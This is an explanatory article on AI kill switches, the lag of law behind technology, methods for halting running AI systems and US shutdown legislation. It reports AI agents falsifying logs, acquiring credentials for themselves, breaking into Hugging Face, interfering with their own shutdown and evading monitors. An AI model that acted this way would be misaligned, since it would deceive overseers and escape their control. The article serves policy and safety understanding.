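# AI kill switches and the pace of AI regulation

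## What a kill switch is and why law lags behind technology

An AI kill switch is any mechanism for rapidly halting an AI system, or for cutting off the power, network connections or accounts it needs to act. In 2026, policymakers in the United States proposed requiring kill switches, and some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. These proposals are part of a wider debate about how fast the law on AI should move. Scholars of technology law have long held that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which they call the pacing problem, but they disagree about whether lawmakers should try to close the gap.

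### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as text, an image or a command to another program. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the model does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, developers train a model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable general-purpose models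 of their time are called frontier models.

Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs. The weights usually stay fixed at this stage, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, so a finished model is in effect a large file that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Switching off the computers therefore stops inference but leaves the model intact, and someone can run it again elsewhere. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall these models after release, and the safety report adds that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use them where no one is monitoring.

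People seldom use a model on its own. Developers combine it with other software to make an AI system. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other applications. An agent is a system that takes actions to pursue a goal with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a memory store and control of a computer. A person usually sets the goal in ordinary language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes making plans, creating files and delegating tasks to other agents in its definition.

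Those abilities complicate a shutdown. Halting a chatbot mid-sentence leaves half an answer, but halting an agent while it is moving a company's records may leave the records fragmented and other agents still working on tasks it assigned. A shutdown should bring about a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm, and turning off the power does not always achieve this.

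### What people propose to stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a kill switch as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. Kill switches are standard in heavy industry. At refineries and chemical plants, for example, safety systems halt the process when they detect hazardous conditions. An AI kill switch could interrupt a system's operation or restrict only the activities contributing to the incident.

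The comparison with a factory is imperfect. In Hall's September 2026 article for Scientific American, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, whereas for AI the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". In the same article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. The CSET explainer supports Kahana's description, as it lists many levels at which people can intervene, from the chips to the network. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. The broader the action, the more it disrupts people who had nothing to do with the incident.

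Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, which need not be the company that made the AI. A shutdown capability is a standing technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a system, and shutdown power is the legal authority to order someone to use it. A data-centre company may have the capability but no power over anyone else, while a government agency with the power may not know whom to contact. Before an order can work, according to the explainer, officials have to know where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive action that would end it, who can carry that action out and how to verify the result. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a shutdown capability.

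Proposals for an AI "kill switch" differ in what they target, and the most obvious target is a running system. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since it may only mean unplugging a cable. He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. The two cases differ in whether the defenders know where the system is running and can reach the machines.

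Other proposals leave the model running but have its provider block particular users or programs. For instance, the provider of a commercial model can block a malicious user's network address or restrict the account sending the requests. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced a product called AI Kill Switch, which it advertised as a way to quickly control access to AI models, as a foundation for containing agents. Blocking access does not stop someone who has already downloaded the model's weights.

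Slowing the development of new models is different from using a kill switch, though the two often appear in the same news stories. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, backed the call. Within days Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. A slowdown needs no incident to trigger it, and it would delay training runs that have harmed nobody while leaving every model already in use running. A kill switch stops a particular harm in progress, and the developer remains free to train a successor. The two can overlap, because a training run is itself a process on running machines, and engineers may have to halt one in an emergency.

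### The pacing problem

A kill switch deals with harm that is already under way, whereas most law sets out in advance what people must do, so it depends on lawmakers having some idea of what is coming. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects arguments that lawmakers increasingly lack this foresight, and writers on AI policy still cite it for the term "pacing problem". In an introductory chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, noted that the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen 100,000-fold in a decade and that the number of internet hosts had grown from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008. He argued that legal institutions had slowed down over the same period. Legislatures could take up only a small share of the issues before them and often acted only after a disaster, regulatory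 agencies had to complete more and more analysis before issuing a regulation, and courts were designed to follow precedent.

Marchant distinguished this slowness from another fault, writing laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a series of increasingly strict air-pollution requirements to a specific ozone limit, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The failure arose without any new technology, because Congress had built requirements around a number that the same law allowed an agency to change. This suggests that careful drafting can prevent some of the problems people usually expect faster lawmaking to solve.

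Long series of figures document the growth of technology, while the evidence that law lags behind consists largely of examples and experts' statements. Marchant granted that researchers dispute how much American rulemaking has slowed. A count of internet hosts also cannot show how often legal requirements go out of date, since many requirements do not depend on the number of hosts.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and an advocate of innovation, gave a broader explanation in an essay for The Bridge (2018). Technologies such as sensors, cloud computing and machine learning build on one another while computing gets cheaper. People also adopt new products quickly and then resist losing them, and American government has accumulated so many patches that it adapts badly. On this account, much of the pacing problem is political. Thierer quoted the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who said "There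 has always been a pacing problem" but worries that the pace has picked up. Both Thierer and Marchant cite the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, in which an appeals court in 2001 was judging conduct from six years earlier, in an industry that had since changed.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes three delays in governing robots that run on general-purpose models. Observational lag is the time before authorities can see what is happening, institutional lag is the time before they respond, and distributive lag is the time before support reaches the people who bear the costs. The paper is forward-looking and acknowledges that direct evidence on the use of such robots is limited. The distinction is still useful because a faster legislature would shorten only the institutional lag. Observational lag has already occurred with generative AI. Many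 of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes why it is hard to know which law to pass. While a technology is young, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that steering it is slow and expensive. The best-known line on the problem, reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." This problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, is separate from the pacing problem and would remain even if law changed as fast as technology.

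*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a conflict between knowledge and control. Experience with a technology reveals its risks but also creates companies, workers and customers with an interest in keeping it as it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

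The UCLA article shows that people have managed some technological risks successfully, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. New technologies often carry familiar risks. A new engine, for example, may emit pollutants that are already known. Civil aviation became very safe even though its accidents are rare and hard to model, in part because a limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of backup. The article finds risks harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, so aviation's record gives only modest reassurance that AI's risks can be managed.

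In his book, Collingridge advised making decisions that people can later reverse or correct, rather than relying on better forecasting. This leaves people some control after a technology has matured. A working kill switch is a small part of this approach, since it keeps one kind of correction available after a system is in use. Releasing open weights goes against this approach, because no later decision can undo the release.

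### Whether law should try to keep up

Marchant saw two basic responses to the pacing problem: slow or stop the technology, or make the legal system better at adapting. Based on history, Marchant judged the first highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. The chapter's suggestions for the second included compulsory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. Regulation with a built-in revision procedure is now called adaptive regulation. Meanwhile, the heads of the companies that build the technology are among those who now support slowing it, which few would have predicted in 2011.

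Hard law is law that the state can enforce directly, such as statutes, regulations and court judgments. Soft law covers codes, guidelines and commitments that the state can't enforce directly. Thierer also includes industry best practices, agency guidance and negotiations among interested groups. Officials and companies can revise soft law far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but critics object that it is lax or open to abuse.

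A rule is a legal requirement whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a duty to report any model whose training used more than a stated amount of computing. A principle states a general aim, such as taking reasonable care to prevent serious harm, and regulators or judges decide what it requires when they apply it. Legal writers often call a principle a "standard", which is easily confused with a technical standard, a detailed specification that a standards body writes and a law may refer to. Both hard law and soft law contain rules and principles. A threshold can be obsolete within a year, while a duty of reasonable care remains in force for generations and its practical meaning changes from case to case.

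The claim that governance may need to evolve more slowly than the technology can mean two things. It can mean that lawmakers cannot keep up, which is a factual claim about institutions that can be tested against evidence on how long laws take to pass and how soon they become outdated. It can also mean that lawmakers should not try to keep up, because hasty law does more damage than late law. This is a recommendation, and evidence about delay cannot establish it without a comparison of the harms of hasty and late law.

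Marchant held the first view and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the second, but accepted that regulating a technology too early can lock in poor choices. Thierer wrote that innovation advocates may well see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit" and called the intuition generally sound. He still wanted some oversight of technologies that could do significant harm. Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an October 2026 article for the Foundation for Economic Education, states its recommendation in the title and criticises legislators for rushing to legislate away AI's risks.

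A dependable kill switch might allow the rest of AI law to change slowly. If operators can end a harm within minutes, legislators might reasonably take years to write the rules, and fewer of their mistakes would be permanent. But a kill switch helps only when somebody has noticed the harm and can reach the machines causing it. It does little against damage that builds up gradually across an economy, with no single incident to halt. It also requires some law of its own, because someone must already have the authority to order a shutdown when an emergency begins.

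## How a running AI system can be stopped

People can interrupt an AI system at many points, from blocking a single request it sends to cutting the electricity to the building that houses it. Feldgoise and colleagues call these points intervention levels. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options as a ladder of six steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

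| Step | Who can act | What it cuts off | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nothing by itself | No one |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent's accounts and connections | Anyone sharing those accounts |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | Developer | The model's outputs | Every customer of the model |
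| 4. Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | The machines in a building | Other tenants of the building |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | The building's links to the outside | Other tenants, and perhaps other users of the same links |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | The building's mains supply | Other tenants, and perhaps the neighbourhood |

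Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented case of moderate danger. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights are not public, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which many companies share. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. They chose a case short of a civilisational emergency because in an emergency officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. In the smaller case those obstacles remain, and someone has to work through the steps one at a time.

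### Detection and the decision to stop

In the Brown example, the agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. More generally, detection fails when a system conceals its actions or when nobody is watching carefully enough.

The leading developers now use AI to monitor their models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a model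 has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule sets in advance what happens when people are unsure, as they usually are in the first half hour of an emergency. It also requires monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers.

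The detection rate of such monitoring is harder to establish. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That claim is made in hindsight, about the incident that prompted the redesign. Anthropic tested its own automated monitor in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks that it had specially designed. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Attacks designed to be hard to spot don't show how often monitoring catches ordinary misbehaviour, though a dangerous agent might well be hard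 to spot too.

Even when an alert comes quickly, people still have to decide whether to stop the system. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its environment's network settings. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not halt the work until two and a half hours after that, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the alert was of the highest priority, the responders took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

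One remedy is to take people out of the decision. OpenAI told Axios that its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and by November it had automated one case. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls the security staff. Automation suits this case because the boundary is clear and no legitimate training job should cross it. Most signs of trouble are more ambiguous, and a system that halts on every one will interrupt a lot of harmless work.

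### Cutting off an agent's access

The most precise stops leave the model running and take away something it needs in order to act. They work because a model produces only text or other data. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and the email is sent only when a separate, conventional program with access to the account carries out that request. People can stop this program by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or severing a connection, whatever the model produces in response. This is a considerable advantage over telling the agent to stop, because models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments.

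Perez distinguishes soft stops, which reduce an agent's permissions or its access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and all its authorisations. Feldgoise and colleagues note that providers of commercial models can block a malicious customer's address or account, and can also refuse requests from a particular harness, the software that turns a model into an agent.

Companies already sell tools for stopping AI agents. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the business-software company Salesforce, offers an Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can be true only for credentials that the software has on record and controls.

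This step fails mainly when the agent has credentials the operator doesn't know about. In the Brown example, the agent creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and there is no complete record of its access, so the firm could revoke every key on its list and the agent would still have others. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts without their operators' knowledge. An operator can revoke a known credential quickly, so most of the delay comes from finding the unknown ones, which in the Brown example could be spread across several hundred victims' systems.

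Preparation can make a system easier to stop. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, lists "excessive agency", giving a system more permission or autonomy than its task requires, among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends granting the narrowest workable permissions and requiring human approval before important actions. Perez points out that neither remedy halts a system that is already running. They do leave less to revoke, and they reduce the number of other programs that break when an operator revokes a shared key.

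### Shutting down the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop its output altogether. OpenAI has explained how it can do this in more detail than most. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every inference workload in the company's research infrastructure, including agents in training, evaluations and data processing. The system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

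An AI agent needs a new round of inference for each step it takes, so its job must send a request to OpenAI's inference engines each time. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. At the job's next request, the engine checks whether the job is still authorised and refuses the request if it isn't, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The 35-second delay occurs because the engines temporarily store recent authorisations instead of checking afresh every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Because the check is in the shared engines, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program.

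Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines reject all requests that depend on it until it is back. An attacker therefore can't keep a frontier job running by disabling the switch. The drawback is that an ordinary fault in one system can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, but the company has evidently decided that this is better than letting the research run without a working switch.

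The delay before anyone orders a pause matters more than the speed of the switch. Under the August targets, an hour could pass between the monitors raising a concern and the responders ordering a pause, and the switch's 35 seconds is about 1% of that. Making the switch half a minute faster would help against an agent that does its damage in seconds, but only if a machine orders the pause.

Control Room covers research, while OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down. Between these two stages, employees begin using a new model in their daily work, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats as a large change in risk. At that point the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring,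 since it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Once the model leaves isolation, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests and actions.

Perez wrote in October 2026 that no frontier developer's published safety framework provided for halting a model that was already running. OpenAI's announcements the next month show that a company can build a way to do this without such a commitment. The company can also remove that system if nothing requires it to keep it.

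Withdrawing a model from service is a much less targeted measure than halting one research job. Every customer loses access, including those who have built the model into their own products. The developer may also be unable to block only the users concerned. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

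### Copied, licensed and open weights

A developer's switch works only on the developer's own machines, so it would not stop the agent in the Brown example. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the modified agent or the hardware that runs it. Even if the developer cancelled the contract and closed its own service to the firm, the agent would keep running.

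Control Room can refuse a job because OpenAI's own inference engines require its approval before they run. Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run them with different software that doesn't require approval, so they don't have to defeat the switch. The same is true of anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Copies are also hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train it, as Colgan and colleagues note. A government might know of every data centre in the country that could train a frontier model and still not know where a copy is running.

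Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) conclude in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that models could become impossible to control once they spread. Most of the measures they list therefore apply before that happens: securing weights against theft, giving selected users access to a model without handing over the file, and limiting open releases of models with high-risk capabilities. They also mention models that would run only on specific hardware, so that a stolen file would be of little use. They rate this idea's technological readiness as low, which on their scale means that there are no functional prototypes.

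Once copies of an AI system are running outside its operator's control, the remaining ideas for stopping it are speculative. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. He told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial, and he thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

### Shutting down a building or its connections

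If the developer can't act, the next option is to contact the data centre's operator, who can disconnect particular machines or all of them without relying on the software. In the Brown example, the colocation operator could presumably isolate the equipment serving one customer without affecting the other tenants. If the operator can't tell which machines the agent is using, it may also have to disconnect machines the agent isn't using.

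Officials first have to find the building where the system is running. Colgan and colleagues list failure to locate the agent among the main ways a shutdown order could fail. Barnett and colleagues say many of their measures require knowing where chips are. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, but say chips that securely report their own location are still at an early stage.

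The operator may also be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time. An operator that disconnects a paying customer on a stranger's word risks losing business and perhaps being sued. Vermeer made the same point about the whole industry. Shutting down a system disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position, and he told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for companies to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build.

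If the operator won't act, authorities could try to cut off the data centre's internet connection from outside, through the carriers that transport its traffic and the exchanges where networks meet. This would leave the agent running but unable to reach the hospitals and utilities it had broken into. It would also leave the machines intact for investigators, which a power cut might not.

Disconnecting an AI agent requires closing every network path, because a single missed link leaves it connected. Each path belongs to a private company, so officials must reach all of these companies. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for compelling them as ill-suited, untested or both. Disconnection also cuts off the other tenants, and it may come too late if the agent has already set up a copy somewhere else.

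### Cutting the power

Cutting the electricity becomes relevant only when the earlier steps have failed. According to Colgan and colleagues, those steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Treating each safeguard as a separate chance to catch the problem therefore overstates a plan's safety. If four independent safeguards each failed one time in ten, all four would fail together one time in 10,000, but that calculation does not hold if a single adversary is working on all of them at once.

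Cutting the mains supply to a data centre may not stop an AI system running there, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. Their customers pay for continuous service, so operators install batteries that take over when the mains supply fails and generators that can then run for as long as there is fuel. This equipment works the same way whether the power is cut deliberately or by a storm. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

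Cutting grid power shuts down a data centre only if someone also switches off the backup supply, which is inside the building and under the operator's control. But officials would be cutting the power from outside because the operator had refused to act or could not be reached. If they can get into the building to disable the generators, they can also switch off the servers, so the grid cut adds very little. In the Brown example, the generators would start and the agent would keep running. If the utility could disconnect only a whole line, nearby houses and shops would lose power while the data centre stayed on.

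The law adds a further delay. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that the rules for the American grid do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in this kind of emergency. Their drafters did not imagine that something happening on its own inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but an agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that the realistic way to stop an uncooperative firm is through the courts.

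Colgan and colleagues analyse only the United States, and only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. A power cut is therefore useful only against an agent that runs on known hardware and can't easily move, in a building where someone has already disabled the backup supply. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

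### Chips that need permission to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. If the issuer withheld a renewal, the chip would stop when its licence ran out. This would avoid some of the problems of a power cut, because generators could not keep the chip running and officials would not have to find the building.

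Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a version with a very short licence. Each data-centre chip would have to receive a message from the authorities every minute, and a chip that received none would stop working. Blocking an ordinary stop signal keeps the system running, but blocking this keep-alive signal would shut it down, so an agent would gain nothing by interfering with communications. OpenAI's Control Room follows a similar principle in software.

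A shorter licence lets officials stop a chip sooner but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If chips need a message every minute, officials can stop one within about a minute, but a fault or an attack that took down the issuer's computers would stop them all just as quickly. A month-long licence would survive almost any outage, but an agent could keep running for up to a month after officials decided to stop it. Unless the chip could distinguish between programs, withholding its licence would stop everything running on it, harmful or not.

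Such a chip would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing many independent security circuits throughout each chip, each checking the licence cryptographically, so that disabling a few would not bypass the check. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts hardware controls by how feasible they are for enforcing regulation and verifying treaties. Perez cites both papers for the option of enforcing a stop in hardware.

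Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology are already in use, but that the think tank thought they needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Barnett and colleagues, writing before Petrie's paper appeared, gave hardware-enabled controls on computing their lowest rating for readiness. These judgements are compatible, since a control that deters ordinary customers may be useless against a government or a determined criminal group.

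The other difficulty is getting the mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip, which the Center for a New American Security suggested would require coordination among the countries with access to these chips. Chips sold without it would keep working, and each year of delay adds to their number. Licensing is still the only measure here that could reach a copy of a model whose location nobody knows, so it appeals to people who worry about stolen or open weights. But it would give whoever issues the licences a great deal of power over everyone else's computing.

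### Safe states and ordered shutdown

Many machines are dangerous to stop suddenly. If operators cut all the power to a chemical reactor, the cooling pumps stop, but the reaction may go on producing heat. Perez describes the process plant as a case where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore have to shut the plant down in a particular order. American workplace-safety rules require such plants to write down in advance which conditions call for an emergency shutdown and which qualified operators are responsible for it.

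An escalator is simpler, since the danger is visible and anyone may press the red button. But a sudden stop can injure riders, and people may not press the button when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man later died. On a railway, a halted train also affects other trains on the network, and its passengers may climb out, as they did at Holland Park station in London in 2013.

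Engineers have standard terms for these choices. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

The categories apply reasonably well to AI agents. Refusing an agent's next request for inference resembles a category 0 stop and can leave work half done. A category 1 stop would complete or reverse the current transaction before revoking the agent's access. A category 2 stop would suspend the agent but preserve its memory and logs, which investigators will want.

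A controlled halt takes longer than an abrupt one, and an agent that is doing harm should not carry it out. Designers can instead give the orderly part of the shutdown to conventional software that the agent can't alter. A database, for example, can reverse an unfinished transaction by itself if it was designed to. Perez reports that many deployed agents still lack such safeguards, including rollback, the ability to return a system to an earlier state. Without them, the operator has to choose between letting a harmful agent continue and stopping it abruptly, leaving its work half-finished.

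The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that the requirement doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. A single definition would be hard to write, because a chatbot is safe when it is silent, whereas software that monitors a patient may be safe only when a nurse has taken over. Somebody has to define the safe state for each use before an emergency. Eran Kahana of Stanford told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

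Outsiders can also use a stop procedure against an agent's owner. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent mistook a stranger for its owner and, on the stranger's instructions, shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An agent that obeys any stop command is therefore a risk, and the stop mechanism has to verify who is giving the order.

In the Brown example, halting the agent would not by itself make its victims safe. The credentials it created would still work for anyone who held them, and its changes to the hospitals' systems would remain. The victims would have to find and undo all of this, and a hasty shutdown might destroy records that would help them do so.

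A stopped system also needs to be restarted in an orderly way. OpenAI has described an outage that began when an automatic circuit breaker paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing adjustments based on outdated information, and when the circuit breaker released, all the queued changes ran at once. They took several inference engines out of service together, and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes. OpenAI handled restarting more carefully after the Hugging Face incident. It paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined each workload separately before allowing it to resume. Some were still waiting in mid-August.

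## The case for and against government shutdown powers

Most ways of stopping an AI system depend on a company choosing to use them. None of the proposals in Washington and Sacramento to let officials order a stop had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government less power to prevent harm than some of its supporters suggest.

### The supporters' case

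No American law requires the developer of a frontier model to be able to shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made this point when they introduced, on 23 July, their bill to require a kill switch (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Perez also found no American law written for AI that lets a public authority halt a system in operation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither law lets the officials who receive the reports interrupt the model.

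A developer that has built a shutdown capability, as OpenAI has, may still be slow to use it. The company bears the commercial cost of a stop, as RAND's Michael Vermeer pointed out, while the harm from leaving the model running may fall mostly on people outside the company. Managers therefore have a reason to wait when the evidence is ambiguous. An official would not have the same financial interest in waiting. This argument is plausible, but Lieu's office gives no example of a frontier developer refusing to stop a dangerous system. It cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it.

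The order to Anthropic supports a different argument, that the government will stop AI systems whether or not Congress writes rules for doing so. Officials used export-control law, which Lieu's office called an awkward fit. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. According to Perez, OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". People who fear arbitrary shutdowns therefore also have a reason to want a statute, since it could define when officials may act and let a court review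 what they did.

Supporters also point to public opinion. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence that voters want the Department of Homeland Security to decide when to use that capability.

### Four questions about any stop

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches while the most basic details remain "dangerously unclear". Perez offers a way to check those details, with four questions that any law on stopping a machine has to answer:

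- **What can be stopped?** This includes where people can intervene, how quickly, and what else the stop would damage.
- **Who may stop it?** The law has to name who can give the order and how others can contest it.
- **On what evidence?** Some threshold has to separate a reason to stop from a mere worry.
- **Whose knowledge counts?** The law may listen only to the company, or also to its customers, outside researchers and victims.

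These questions are easy to answer for an escalator but not for an AI agent, because the company usually holds most of the evidence and several other firms may control the machines and accounts involved. In the June dispute, Anthropic clearly could cut off access to its models, and the disagreement was about the other three questions.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it is probably not a response to that incident.

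The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a developer can't escape it by owning its chips and training more cheaply. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, counting their affiliates, took at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

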